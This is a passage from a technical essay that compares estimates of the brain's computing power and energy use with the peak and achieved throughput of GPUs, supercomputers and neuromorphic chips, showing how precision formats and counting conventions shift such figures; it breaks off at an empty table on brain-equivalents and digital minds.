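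Jouppi and colleagues, writing for Google a year later, state that peak performance per TPU rose about 100-fold between the TPU v2 of 2017 and the Ironwood, or 50-fold if both chips use bfloat16. They also say that the peak performance of whole supercomputers grew 3,600-fold, but they don't give the gain with bfloat16 on both sides, which is about 1,800-fold. A developer whose network runs well in eight bits does get the larger gain, because the TPU v2 had no FP8 mode.

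Journalists also mix formats. TechSpot reported that a Rubin module with two GPUs delivers 100 petaflops in four-bit precision. It also reported that the platform's base configuration has roughly 100 times the computing power of the DGX-1, an early Nvidia server that it rated at 170 teraflops in FP16. The 100-petaflop figure is 590 times the 170-teraflop one, but the ratio is 47 when FP16 is used for both.

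The same problem affects charts that compare brain estimates with machines. Carlsmith plots his estimates next to a V100 at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4×10^17. The V100's figure must be its FP16 rating of 125 teraflops, since its FP64 rating is only 7.8. Fugaku's figure matches its score of about 415 petaflops on the FP64 benchmark that put it first in the TOP500 in June 2020. The chart shows Fugaku as equal to 4,000 V100s, but matching it in FP64 would take more than 50,000, even if they ran at their peak rate.

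If we read Carlsmith's brain estimates as 8-bit operations, which would suit synapses that store about one byte each, the V100 and Fugaku are both plotted in the wrong place. The V100 performs 62 trillion INT8 operations per second, half the plotted figure. Fugaku would perform about 3×10^18, eight times the plotted figure, if its processors double their speed each time the bit width halves.

Carlsmith's median estimate for the kind of brain model he considers most closely is about 10^15 FLOP/s, which equals the peak throughput of 8 V100s in FP16, 16 in INT8, 64 in FP32 or 128 in FP64. These corrections don't overturn his conclusion that existing computers cover his plausible range, because that range spans four orders of magnitude. But they matter to anyone who uses the chart to estimate how many chips are needed.

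### Peak and achieved throughput

Even with matching formats, computers rarely come close to their peak. El Capitan reaches 63% of it on LINPACK, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications and suits such machines well. AI developers measure the same thing with model FLOPs utilization:

utilization = tokens processed per second × FLOP per token / peak FLOP/s

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, plus a term for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. Two of the six are for the MAC in the forward pass, and about four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. The guide recommends aiming for a training speed, counted this way, of more than 40% of the chip's advertised FLOP per second.

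Recent training runs can fall well short of that. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 21% of peak for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. It uses a peak of 2,250 teraflops, the dense bfloat16 figure for a lower-power version of the chip. Against the 2,500 teraflops that Epoch AI lists for the B300, the same steady speed would be 19%.

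The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display instead measures how much of the time the chip is active, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains, so it can be high while the chip is waiting for data.

That wait is the main reason for the gap when a language model writes text. The weights sit in separate memory chips, which deliver them more slowly than the arithmetic units could use them. The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to this case, gives the highest speed a task can reach:

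speed ≤ min(peak FLOP/s, bytes read per second × FLOP per byte)

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, studied a version of the H100 with a peak of 835 teraflops in bfloat16 and a memory bandwidth of 3.9 trillion bytes per second. To keep this chip fully busy, a task must perform 835 / 3.9 ≈ 214 FLOP for every byte it reads from memory.

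When the model reads a prompt of 2,000 tokens, it fetches each weight once and uses it 2,000 times. A bfloat16 weight takes up two bytes and each use takes two FLOP, so this is 2,000 FLOP per byte, far more than the chip needs to run at peak. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, so it uses each weight only once per fetch, which is one FLOP per byte. That limits the chip to 3.9 teraflops, less than 0.5% of peak. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) uses two FLOP per byte, which is the figure for one-byte weights. In *FengHuang* (2025), the language model Qwen3 needs about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP for writing as for reading.

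Serving many users at once helps because the chip can use each fetched weight for all of them. Reaching 214 FLOP per byte this way would take 214 simultaneous requests. Attention still has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, so that part stays limited by memory however many users there are.

Measurements by Siavashi and colleagues agree with this. The chip's arithmetic pipeline was 73% to 97% busy on the main matrix multiplications while four language models read fresh prompts, but only 6.5% to 12.7% busy while they wrote text for one to eight users. These lower figures still overstate useful throughput, because the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows and each user fills only one row. They are 64 times too high for one user and 8 times too high for eight, so the average reading of 9.4% corresponds to about 0.15% of peak for one user and 1.2% for eight.

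Memory bandwidth explains only part of the loss. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares the measured time to write one token for a single user with the shortest time memory bandwidth would allow. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the H100 reached only 19% to 31% of the speed that bandwidth allows. The L4, a much smaller Nvidia chip, reached 35% to 81%. If bandwidth were the only obstacle, both would be near 100%, so something else must also be slowing the H100. Unfilled blocks and the time to launch each operation are plausible causes.

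Memory also changes the comparison between the A100 and the Rubin. The 80-gigabyte A100 reads 2.04 terabytes per second. The June datasheet lists 22 terabytes per second for the Rubin, but Nvidia's current product page has lowered this to 19.2 and left the petaflops unchanged. At 19.2, the Rubin reads 9.4 times as fast as the A100. Four-bit weights take up a quarter as much space as 16-bit ones, so if a developer also switches to four bits, the Rubin can read about 38 times as many weights per second. That is the relevant gain for a task limited by memory speed, and it is less than a quarter of the advertised 160-fold gain.

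Storing the brain's synaptic weights would take thousands of V100s, or at least about 350 Rubins at one byte per synapse. Carlsmith's median estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would be less than 0.1% of those Rubins' combined peak in FP16.

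## Does the brain use less energy per operation than chips do?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it handles 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, each event uses 0.02 to 0.2 picojoules (pJ). At Carlsmith's lowest firing rate and synapse count, there would be only 10^13 events per second, each using 2 pJ. Published figures for machines range from under 0.06 pJ per synaptic operation, for the neuromorphic design that Ma and colleagues cite, to almost 10 million pJ, for a computer cluster simulating a patch of cortex. Much of that range comes from differences in what each author counts as an operation and how much of the machine's power they divide by the count.

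### What the 20 watts pay for

The physicist Karlheinz Meier, who built neuromorphic hardware at Heidelberg, divided the brain's power use between neurons and synapses. As Sandberg reports the calculation, 10^11 neurons each fire about once a second and use 10^-10 joules per spike, for a total of 10 watts. The brain's 10^15 synapses each receive about one signal a second and use 10^-14 joules to transmit it, which adds another 10 watts.

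A synaptic transmission on its own therefore uses 0.01 pJ. But each transmission requires a spike, and in Meier's figures one spike reaches 10,000 synapses, so each synapse's share of the spike's energy is another 0.01 pJ. The total is 0.02 pJ per transmission, the same as 20 watts divided by 10^15 transmissions per second. Counting each spike as one operation instead gives 200 pJ per operation for the same 20 watts.

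Sandberg also calculates the figures from ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. A spike uses about 10^9 ATP molecules and a transmission about 10^5. Each molecule supplies roughly 10^-19 joules, so the results match Meier's numbers.

Detailed energy budgets don't support an even split. In a 2003 budget cited by Sandberg, spikes take 13% of the brain's energy, releasing and recycling transmitter and moving calcium take about 1%, and maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes 38%. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) attributes 12% of the energy of grey matter, the tissue that holds most synapses, to transmitter recycling and presynaptic calcium, a separate 49% to synaptic transmission, and 20% to resting voltage. In white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance fibres, all signalling takes only 18%. The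 paper also reports that a demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or 1 watt. A chip's power usually rises far more when it starts work.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) split the cortex's energy use by function instead, into communication and computation. In *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, Balasubramanian (2021) describes communication as moving information from one place to another unchanged, as the optic nerve does, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating some hidden quantity from its inputs and encoding the estimate in the intervals between its spikes. They assign 0.1 watts of ATP to computation and 3.5 watts to communication, 35 times as much.

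The table divides each of these amounts of power by the same number of events.

| Power charged to the event | Watts | At 10^14 events per second | At 10^15 events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole brain | 20 | 0.2 pJ | 0.02 pJ |
| Synaptic transmission, at 49% | 9.8 | 0.1 pJ | 0.01 pJ |
| Communication and computation in the cortex | 3.6 | 0.036 pJ | 0.0036 pJ |
| Transmitter release, recycling and calcium, at 1% | 0.2 | 0.002 pJ | 0.0002 pJ |
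| Computation in the cortex | 0.1 | 0.001 pJ | 0.0001 pJ |

The estimate in the 49% row is too high, because white matter spends a smaller share of its energy on synapses. The estimates for the cortex are somewhat too low, because they divide the cortex's power by the whole brain's events. Authors also disagree about where the 20 watts go. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* assigns all of them to the cortex.

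Chip figures vary for the same reason. Spikey, an early neuromorphic chip, processed about 7×10^8 synaptic events per second in an experiment described in *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014). The whole system drew 6 watts, or about 9,000 pJ per event. The chip alone drew less than 0.6 watts, or at most about 1,000 pJ per event. Most of the chip's power went to digital communication circuits outside the network, and by the paper's estimate the transmissions themselves used about a tenth of it.

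The gap between the energy used for arithmetic and for moving data is even wider on conventional chips. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 0.02 pJ, while fetching them from memory can take about 1,300 pJ.

If both figures include everything, the brain's 0.02 to 0.2 pJ stands against at least 1,300 pJ, and the brain uses 6,500 to 65,000 times less. If both include computation only, Levy and Calvert's split gives the brain 0.0001 to 0.001 pJ against 0.02 pJ for the addition, and its lead shrinks to a factor of 20 to 200. With 8-bit additions it would be smaller again. The chip draws level only when its figure covers the bare addition and the brain's figure covers everything, including the upkeep of its cells. (All of these quantities lie far above Landauer's limit, since 0.02 pJ would pay for nearly seven million bit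 erasures.)

### Synaptic operations against FLOPS

IBM introduced TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons, in 2014. Its paper in *Science* reported 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt for the chip and 4.5 billion FLOPS per watt for the most efficient supercomputer of the time. The first figure is about ten times the second, but they count different operations. The supercomputer's operations are additions and multiplications of 64-bit floating-point numbers, while a synaptic operation on TrueNorth adds a nine-bit integer weight to a running total.

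Converting both figures to bit-operations with the product rule reverses the order. TrueNorth's 46 billion operations per joule become about 4×10^11 bit-operations, at nine for each one-bit spike. The supercomputer's 4.5 billion FLOP per joule are at most 2.25 billion multiply-accumulates (MACs) of 4,096 bit-operations each. That makes about 9×10^12 bit-operations per joule, at most 22 times TrueNorth's figure. The product rule counts the extra bits in wide numbers even when a task doesn't need them, so this comparison is no better than IBM's ratio for judging the two machines.

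TrueNorth's energy per operation also depends on its workload. The figure of 46 billion operations per joule, or 22 pJ each, was for a typical network. With more active synapses and higher firing rates, IBM reported 400 billion, or 2.5 pJ each, because the chip's fixed power was spread over more operations. Published tables usually give the higher energy. *Power, Energy and Speed of Embedded and Server Multi-Cores* (2015) lists 26 pJ per synaptic event, which is 130 to 1,300 times the brain's figure.

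An ordinary processor uses far more energy than TrueNorth to run TrueNorth's own networks. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) gives 5.7 microjoules (µJ, a million pJ) per synaptic event for IBM's TrueNorth simulator on a four-core Intel processor, excluding the processor's baseline power. That is about 220,000 times TrueNorth's 26 pJ. This ratio shows how inefficiently a general-purpose processor imitates TrueNorth, but nobody would choose that processor, or that kind of network, to do the same job with little energy. IBM's later chip, NorthPole, runs ordinary quantized networks without spikes, and IBM compares it with GPUs by the number of images classified per joule.

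In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips, and gave its speed in three units. On conventional deep networks it reaches up to 20 quadrillion operations per second. Counted in synapses with 8-bit weights, its speed is more than 380 trillion a second, and counted in neuron operations it is more than 240 trillion. Intel gave its efficiency as 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, or 0.067 pJ per operation, which is within the brain's range.

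A footnote to the announcement accounts for most of the 53-fold gap between the two larger speeds. Intel measured efficiency on a network with 2,048 neurons per layer, so two neighbouring layers have about 4.2 million possible connections. Pruning removed 90% of these, leaving 420,000, and only 10% of the neurons were active at a time, so the chips had to process about 42,000 connections. Intel appears to count all 4.2 million. If so, the chips perform only about 1% of the 20 quadrillion operations counted per second, or 200 trillion, which is within the machine's limit of 380 trillion synapses per second.

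The benchmark *NeuroBench* requires both the dense count, 4.2 million, and the effective count, 42,000. Hala Point uses about 6.7 pJ per effective operation. Dividing its maximum power, 2,600 watts, by 380 trillion synapses per second gives nearly the same result, 6.8 pJ. This is 34 to 340 times the brain's figure, but the machine appears to match the brain when the dense count is used.

Intel compared Hala Point to an owl's brain based on its 1.15 billion neurons. Measured by synaptic operations, Hala Point's 380 trillion per second would match a human brain. But it has room for only 128 billion synapses, about 110 per neuron, and a human brain has at least 780 times as many synapses in total.

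DeepSouth, a neuromorphic supercomputer planned in Sydney, would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, "rivalling the estimated rate of operations in the human brain", according to Western Sydney University's December 2023 announcement, *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer*. This is a reasonable claim about synaptic events, since 2.28×10^14 lies between 10^14 and 10^15. But the US standards agency NIST has described the brain as performing the equivalent of an exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, on 20 watts. By that figure DeepSouth would reach 0.02% of the brain's speed, and the brain would use 0.00002 pJ per operation, a thousandth of the lowest whole-brain figure in the table.

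The blog post *Deep South* (2023) compared DeepSouth's 228 trillion synaptic operations per second with the quintillions of operations per second of the fastest supercomputers, and concluded that DeepSouth wouldn't be the fastest computer in the world. By the same method, a single A100 is faster than DeepSouth, at 312 trillion 8-bit MACs per second. But an A100 reaches that speed only on dense blocks of numbers that are already close to its arithmetic units, while spikes arrive irregularly and each one requires fetching weights from different places in memory.

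### 200 kilowatts or 250 watts

Estimates of the power a brain-scale computer would need differ even more than the figures for chips. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss put it at more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity consumes. Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would correspond to 4×10^20 operations per second, more than most brain estimates, since the world's computers then used about 25 nanojoules (nJ, a thousand pJ) per operation on average. That average includes many old, inefficient machines. A graphics card of the time, the Titan X, used 0.04 nJ per FLOP at its peak, which would cut Krauss's figure to 16 gigawatts. A computer with the card's efficiency would need 40 kilowatts to run at Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s.

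An exchange on an online forum had a narrower gap, which is easier to take apart. One writer assumed 10^15 FLOP/s and 5×10^9 FLOP per joule, and got 200 kilowatts. A critic replied that the brain needs only about 10^14 low-precision operations per second, one for each synaptic event, and that one A100 can do more than 10^15 on 250 watts. The critic said that the first estimate was off by three orders of magnitude. (The critic also wrote "TOP/s" for tensor operations per second. Most engineers would read this as trillions of operations per second, which would make the estimate a trillion times larger.)

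The two power figures differ by a factor of 800. A factor of 10 comes from the number of operations, because Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse and the writer took the middle of that range. The other factor of 80 comes from energy per operation. The A100's rated efficiency for 4-bit integers, 5×10^12 operations per joule, is 1,000 times the writer's figure, but the critic counted the whole chip's power for work that would occupy 8% of the chip, which reduces the factor to 80.

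The table makes one change at a time, using the A100's peak speeds and a power of 250 watts.

| Change | Operations per second | Operations per joule | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10^15 | 5×10^9 | 200 kW |
| One operation per synaptic event instead of ten | 10^14 | 5×10^9 | 20 kW |
| An A100's peak in FP64 instead of a supercomputer's efficiency | 10^14 | 7.8×10^10 | 1.3 kW |
| FP16 instead of FP64 | 10^14 | 1.25×10^12 | 80 W |
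| INT8 instead of FP16 | 10^14 | 2.5×10^12 | 40 W |
| INT4 instead of INT8 | 10^14 | 5×10^12 | 20 W |
| The whole chip's power, although 92% of its capacity is idle | 10^14 | 4×10^11 | 250 W |

The writer had taken 5×10^9 from a list of supercomputers, which normally gives measured FP64 speeds and the power of entire machines. Using one chip's peak instead accounts for a factor of 16, and using narrower numbers accounts for another 64. The writer guessed that most of the difference came from the GPU's specialization in matrix arithmetic. The table partly supports this, because the A100's matrix units are disproportionately fast on narrow numbers. If speed only doubled with each halving of width, moving from 64 bits to 4 would give a factor of 16.

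Carlsmith and the critic hardly disagreed on the number of operations. The critic thought the upper end of Carlsmith's range rested mostly on one expert's outlying estimate. The critic's own best guess was less than one FLOP per event for an algorithm adapted to silicon.

The sixth row comes to 20 watts, the same as the brain's power, so by this calculation an A100 doing 4-bit arithmetic already uses no more energy per operation than the brain does at 10^14 events per second. But one A100 can't hold the brain's weights. At four bits each, 10^14 synapses take up 50 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 of the 250-watt, 40-gigabyte chips. At full power those chips would draw 312 kilowatts, more than the estimate the critic set out to correct. They would be idle most of the time and draw less, but even at 50 watts each they would draw more than 60 kilowatts.

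### The same circuit on different machines

Neither forum estimate used measurements of a computer running a brain-like network. Such measurements exist for one circuit, a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Every machine simulates the same network, so a synaptic event is the same on all of them.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected the results. It defines the energy per synaptic event as the electricity drawn at the wall socket during the simulation, excluding network construction, divided by the number of events simulated. Ten seconds of simulated activity produce about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026)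 later added a result on four IPUs, Graphcore processors that keep memory next to each of their many cores.

| Machine | Year | Speed | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer cluster, fastest setting | 2018 | 2.5 times slower than real time | 9.9 µJ |
| Computer cluster, most economical setting | 2018 | 4.6 times slower | 5.8 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine | 2018 | 20 times slower | 4.4 µJ |
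| Nvidia V100 GPU | 2018 | 1.8 times slower | 0.47 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, new software | 2019 | real time | 0.60 µJ |
| Server with two processors | 2022 | 1.5 times faster | 0.33 µJ |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 3.7 times faster | 0.074 µJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 programmable chips | 2023 | 20 times faster | 0.048 µJ |
| Four Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 22.7 times faster | 0.013 µJ |

At the RTX 4090's 0.074 µJ per synaptic event, 10^14 events per second would take 7.4 megawatts, about 30,000 times the critic's 250 watts. Even at the IPUs' 0.013 µJ, they would take 1.3 megawatts.

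The neuromorphic machine did no better than the GPUs. Earlier tests of SpiNNaker had given 0.02 and 0.11 µJ per event, according to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), but its first run of this circuit used 5.9 µJ per event by the original paper's calculation and 4.4 µJ in the table of Senk and colleagues. SpiNNaker was designed for time steps of 1 millisecond, and the circuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. To run it accurately, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues had to slow the machine down 20-fold (*Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, 2018). *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* attributes the poor result to this slowdown and to the need to put only 80 neurons on each core. A slower run draws power for longer while processing the same number of events. A year later, better software let the same chips run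 the circuit in real time and cut the energy per event to about a seventh.

Faster hardware doesn't always use less energy per event. A Jetson TX2, a small GPU for embedded devices, used 0.3 µJ per event, less than the V100, but ran 25 times slower than real time.

The last few rows are hard to compare because they don't all count the same parts of the hardware. Schöfmann and colleagues divided 11,362 joules by 222.6 million spikes with 3,880 targets each, which gives 13 nJ per event. Their figure counts only the power of the processors, while neuroAIx's 48 nJ includes external memory and other parts of the boards. They note that this difference may explain part of their 3.6-fold advantage. For another programmable chip, one study gives 21 nJ, or 9 nJ for the chip's logic alone.

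The energy per synaptic event also includes energy used for other work, such as updating neurons. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulator updates each neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. That makes about 770 million updates across the circuit, compared with 960 million synaptic events, or about 0.8 updates per event. If the circuit fired a tenth as often, there would be about eight updates per event, and the energy per event would rise on the same hardware. The circuit's neurons average 3.2 spikes per second, at least three times Carlsmith's rate for the brain, so the measured figures are probably somewhat too low for a brain-like level of activity.

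Van Albada and colleagues argue that a fair comparison also has to fix the accuracy, because a simulation can run arbitrarily fast if it is allowed to be inaccurate enough. They compared firing rates, the irregularity of spikes and the correlations between neurons. SpiNNaker with 16-bit weights did as well on these measures as the cluster did with 64-bit numbers. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same even if every weight is set to its group's average. A simulator could then store one weight per group instead of 300 million individual weights, and avoid most of the memory traffic that dominates its energy use. It would pass the benchmark, but it couldn't simulate learning, which changes weights individually.

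Senk and colleagues estimate that the brain uses 0.019 to 0.76 pJ per synaptic event, and say the best machines use five to six orders of magnitude more. The IPUs' 13 nJ per event is 17,000 to 700,000 times the brain's estimated energy, so the gap is between four and six orders. At the 0.02 to 0.2 pJ used above, a square millimetre of real cortex would need 20 to 190 microwatts for the circuit's 960 million events per second, while SpiNNaker needs about 580 watts to run the circuit in real time.

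That gap measures the extra energy needed to imitate neurons spike by spike on digital hardware. It would shrink if a different network did the same task with fewer operations, but a benchmark with a fixed circuit can't show this. *NeuroBench* therefore has two tracks. The first scores an algorithm independently of hardware, by its accuracy, memory footprint, sparsity of activity, and dense and effective operation counts. The second fixes the task, lets entrants choose both algorithm and chip, and measures accuracy, speed and power on the real machine.

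Intel's best results for its neuromorphic chips are of this second type. Intel reports that the chips have run AI models and solved optimization problems with 100 times less energy than conventional processors, and up to 50 times faster. These were mostly small problems, such as processing live audio and video, where inputs arrive one at a time. A GPU leaves most of its capacity unused when it processes single inputs, so the hundredfold saving is real for a camera or a hearing aid. The saving would be much smaller in a data centre, where the GPU can process hundreds of inputs together.

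## How far do the conventions alone move an estimate of the brain?

Suppose neuroscientists had established that the brain has 10^14 synapses and that a spike reaches each of them once a second on average, for a total of 10^14 synaptic events per second. An author could still convert that number into anything from 1.6×10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The table below varies only the accounting conventions.

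| What the author counts | FLOP per event | Brain estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit weight and a one-bit spike, priced in FP32 MACs by the product rule | 1/64 | 1.6×10^12 |
| One bit per event, 64 bits to a FLOP | 1/64 | 1.6×10^12 |
| One accumulate per event | 1 | 10^14 |
| One MAC per event | 2 | 2×10^14 |
| 50 FLOP per event | 50 | 5×10^15 |
| One FLOP per synapse in every 1-millisecond step | 1,000 | 10^17 |

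The simplest rule counts one accumulate per event. Counting a MAC instead, as authors thinking of ordinary neural networks do, doubles the estimate. Others think imitating a synapse takes more than an addition. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed for changing conductances, learning and the decision to fire, and reached at least 6×10^16 FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and five spikes per second, so this is about 50 FLOP per event. The highest figure in the table comes from a simulator that updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, although a spike arrives in only one of those updates.

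The two lowest figures agree because both conventions happen to equate 64 events with one FLOP. Freitas's convention packs 64 one-bit events into a 64-bit word. Under the product rule, an event takes 8 bit-operations, so the brain performs 8×10^14 bit-operations per second. An FP32 MAC takes 1,024 bit-operations, or 512 per FLOP, so one FLOP is equivalent to 64 events.

The result of this last conversion also depends on the rule for counting the event. Including the running total of a neuron with 1,000 inputs raises the estimate to 4.9×10^12 FLOP/s. The linear rule in the US export controls would count the event as a quarter of an FP32 MAC, which gives 5×10^13 FLOP/s. Using the product rule but counting the event in 8-bit MACs gives 2.5×10^13 operations per second.

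### Bookkeeping and claims about the brain

The table spans a factor of 64,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude. Part of that spread comes from conventions, which no discovery about the brain could show to be wrong. The rest depends on how neurons work.

Dividing by 64 is a convention, because the length of a computer's word has nothing to do with neurons. But the rule also depends on a claim about the brain, that a spike carries one bit. If the timing of a spike matters to the nearest millisecond, a neuron that fires once a second can send up to about 11 bits per spike, which raises the estimate to as much as 1.8×10^13 FLOP/s.

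The choice between an accumulate and a MAC is mostly a matter of convention too, because a spike counts as 1 and multiplying a weight by 1 changes nothing. It becomes an assumption about the brain if a synapse passes on some spikes more strongly than others, because the computer then has to multiply the weight by a graded number. Using 8-bit weights is also an assumption about the brain. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from synapses in the rat hippocampus, that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. Using 4.7 bits instead of 8 would lower the bit-operation estimate by about 40%.

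The figure of 50 FLOP per event is entirely a claim about the brain. An experiment could in principle test it by finding the simplest model that predicts a real neuron's output from its inputs. Carlsmith explains that this is hard because researchers can neither record from all of a neuron's synapses at once nor stimulate them all, so they don't know what input patterns the neuron receives in a living brain. Without that data, some experts start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biophysics and ask for evidence that each simplification is safe. Experts can therefore reach very different numbers of FLOP per event from the same evidence.

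Counting by time steps mixes the brain's computation with the simulator's. If a synapse does nothing between spikes, a program that skips idle synapses gets the same result with one update per spike instead of 1,000, so the factor of 1,000 describes only the simulator. Even when a synapse's strength decays smoothly between spikes, the program can often calculate the whole decay when the next spike arrives. The 1,000 updates are necessary only if something happens between spikes that no such shortcut can capture. Replacing 1-millisecond steps with the 0.1-millisecond steps used to simulate a patch of cortex also raises the estimate from 10^17 to 10^18.

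Counting only synaptic events also leaves out the neurons' own updates. At one update per millisecond, 10^11 neurons need 10^14 updates per second, the same as the number of synaptic events per second. If each update takes ten FLOP, the neurons need 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times what the synapses need at one accumulate per event.

Time steps can easily cause confusion, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It estimates that a simulation of spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith points out that this doesn't fit the method used in the rest of their table. Multiplying their 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOP per time step and 1,000 steps per second gives 10^19 FLOP/s. Counting 10 FLOP per spike instead, at one spike per second, would give 10^16 FLOP/s.

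Claims about how much detail a brain model needs can change an estimate more than everything in the table above. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at their workshop on brain emulation, the consensus fell between 10^18 and 10^25.

### When the biology matters more

Carlsmith's ranges for synapse counts and firing rates together span two orders of magnitude, from 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The 1 to 100 FLOP he allows per event add two more, giving his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The biological estimates and the assumption about how much computation a synapse does therefore contribute equally to the width of the range.

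Carlsmith attributes the differences among earlier estimates, which run from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly to synapse counts and firing rates. This explains the differences among Merkle's synapse-count estimate and those of Mead and Tegmark, which all count one operation per event, but not the whole range. Freitas's and Bostrom's estimates are at the two ends, and nearly half of the gap between them comes from their conventions for converting spikes to operations. Carlsmith acknowledges that he did not investigate how the different units compare with FLOP/s.

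Among estimates that count each event as one or two FLOP, the choice of unit changes the result by a factor of 2, while the biological assumptions change it by a factor of 100. Once one estimate counts time steps or divides bits by 64, the conventions make more difference than the biology.

The two kinds of uncertainty also interact, because the choice between counting events and counting time steps matters more when the average firing rate is lower. A time-step count ignores the firing rate and varies only with the synapse count. It is 1,000 times the event count if the average neuron fires once a second, and 10,000 times if it fires once every ten seconds.

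### FLOP/s from storage

Ma and Guo (2025) estimate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* that the brain's computing power is between 8.6×10^16 and 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. They model the brain as small groups of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes.

Ma and Guo get the lower part of their range by counting spikes. They assume 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 additions per spike (one for nearly every synapse) and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron can fire given its recovery time. This gives 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. Apart from the firing rate, the method is the same as counting one accumulate per event, and at one spike per second it would give 8.6×10^13 to 8.6×10^14 FLOP/s. Ma and Guo present their figure as a maximum, which makes it a kind of peak throughput. But the brain couldn't supply the energy to reach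 it, because the assumed firing rate is hundreds of times Sandberg's limit of 3.1 spikes per second.

The highest figure comes from storage. Ma and Guo estimate that the brain stores 7.48×10^18 bytes, or about 6×10^19 bits, and assume that it works through all of them every 50 milliseconds. They count one FLOP for every three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and a result:

6×10^19 bits / (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 s) ≈ 6.2×10^18 FLOP/s

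The bit width is in the denominator, so the same brain would perform 5×10^19 operations per second if the numbers had 8 bits. Most of the patterns in the simulations of ten neurons repeated every 288 milliseconds, and using that period as the time would lower the result to about 10^18.

The storage figure is a very strong claim about the brain. With their 5,000 synapses per neuron, it comes to about 139,000 bits per synapse, and it assumes that neurons can distinguish spike times down to the Planck time, 5.4×10^-44 seconds. Their more cautious estimate makes the same assumption but combines the groups of neurons more simply, and its 8.24×10^15 bytes convert to 6.9×10^15 FLOP/s. With Bartol's 4.7 bits per synapse, the same formula gives 2.1×10^14 FLOP/s, which is about 30,000 times less than the published maximum and equivalent to almost exactly one MAC per event.

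Ma and Guo defend their estimate with Landauer's principle. They calculate that performing 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s takes at least 2.37 watts, just under the 3 watts they assign to the brain's computing and communication. They assume that each FLOP erases 128 bits, the length of its two inputs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a conventional multiplier erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or about 22,500 bits for the 53-bit significands of two FP64 numbers. At that rate the minimum would be over 400 watts, 20 times the brain's power, so the agreement holds only if a FLOP is a measure of memory traffic rather than arithmetic.

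They also equate the brain with 78,000 of the latest GPUs, although they describe all their figures as double precision (FP64). The GPU count implies about 80 teraflops per card, close to the 82.5 they list for Nvidia's RTX 4090. But 82.5 teraflops is that card's FP32 speed. Its FP64 speed is 64 times lower, so it would take about 4.8 million cards to match their estimate of the brain.

### Brain-equivalents and digital minds

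In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates how much computing a civilisation's energy could support. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts, and Sharma assumes that AI hardware sustains 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits or fewer, so using all of that energy for computing would give 2×10^25 FLOP/s. He divides this by a round figure of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain to get two billion "brain-equivalents", which he describes as a rough yardstick with an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten either way.

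In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality the world's computers could run. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips reach 3.25×10^25 FLOP/s by 2050. If 0.01% of that goes to digital minds and each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure, 3.25 million could run at once.

The table recomputes both results with other brain estimates. It leaves everything else as the authors have it.

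| Rule for the brain | FLOP/s | Sharma's brain-equivalents | Shiller's digital minds in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
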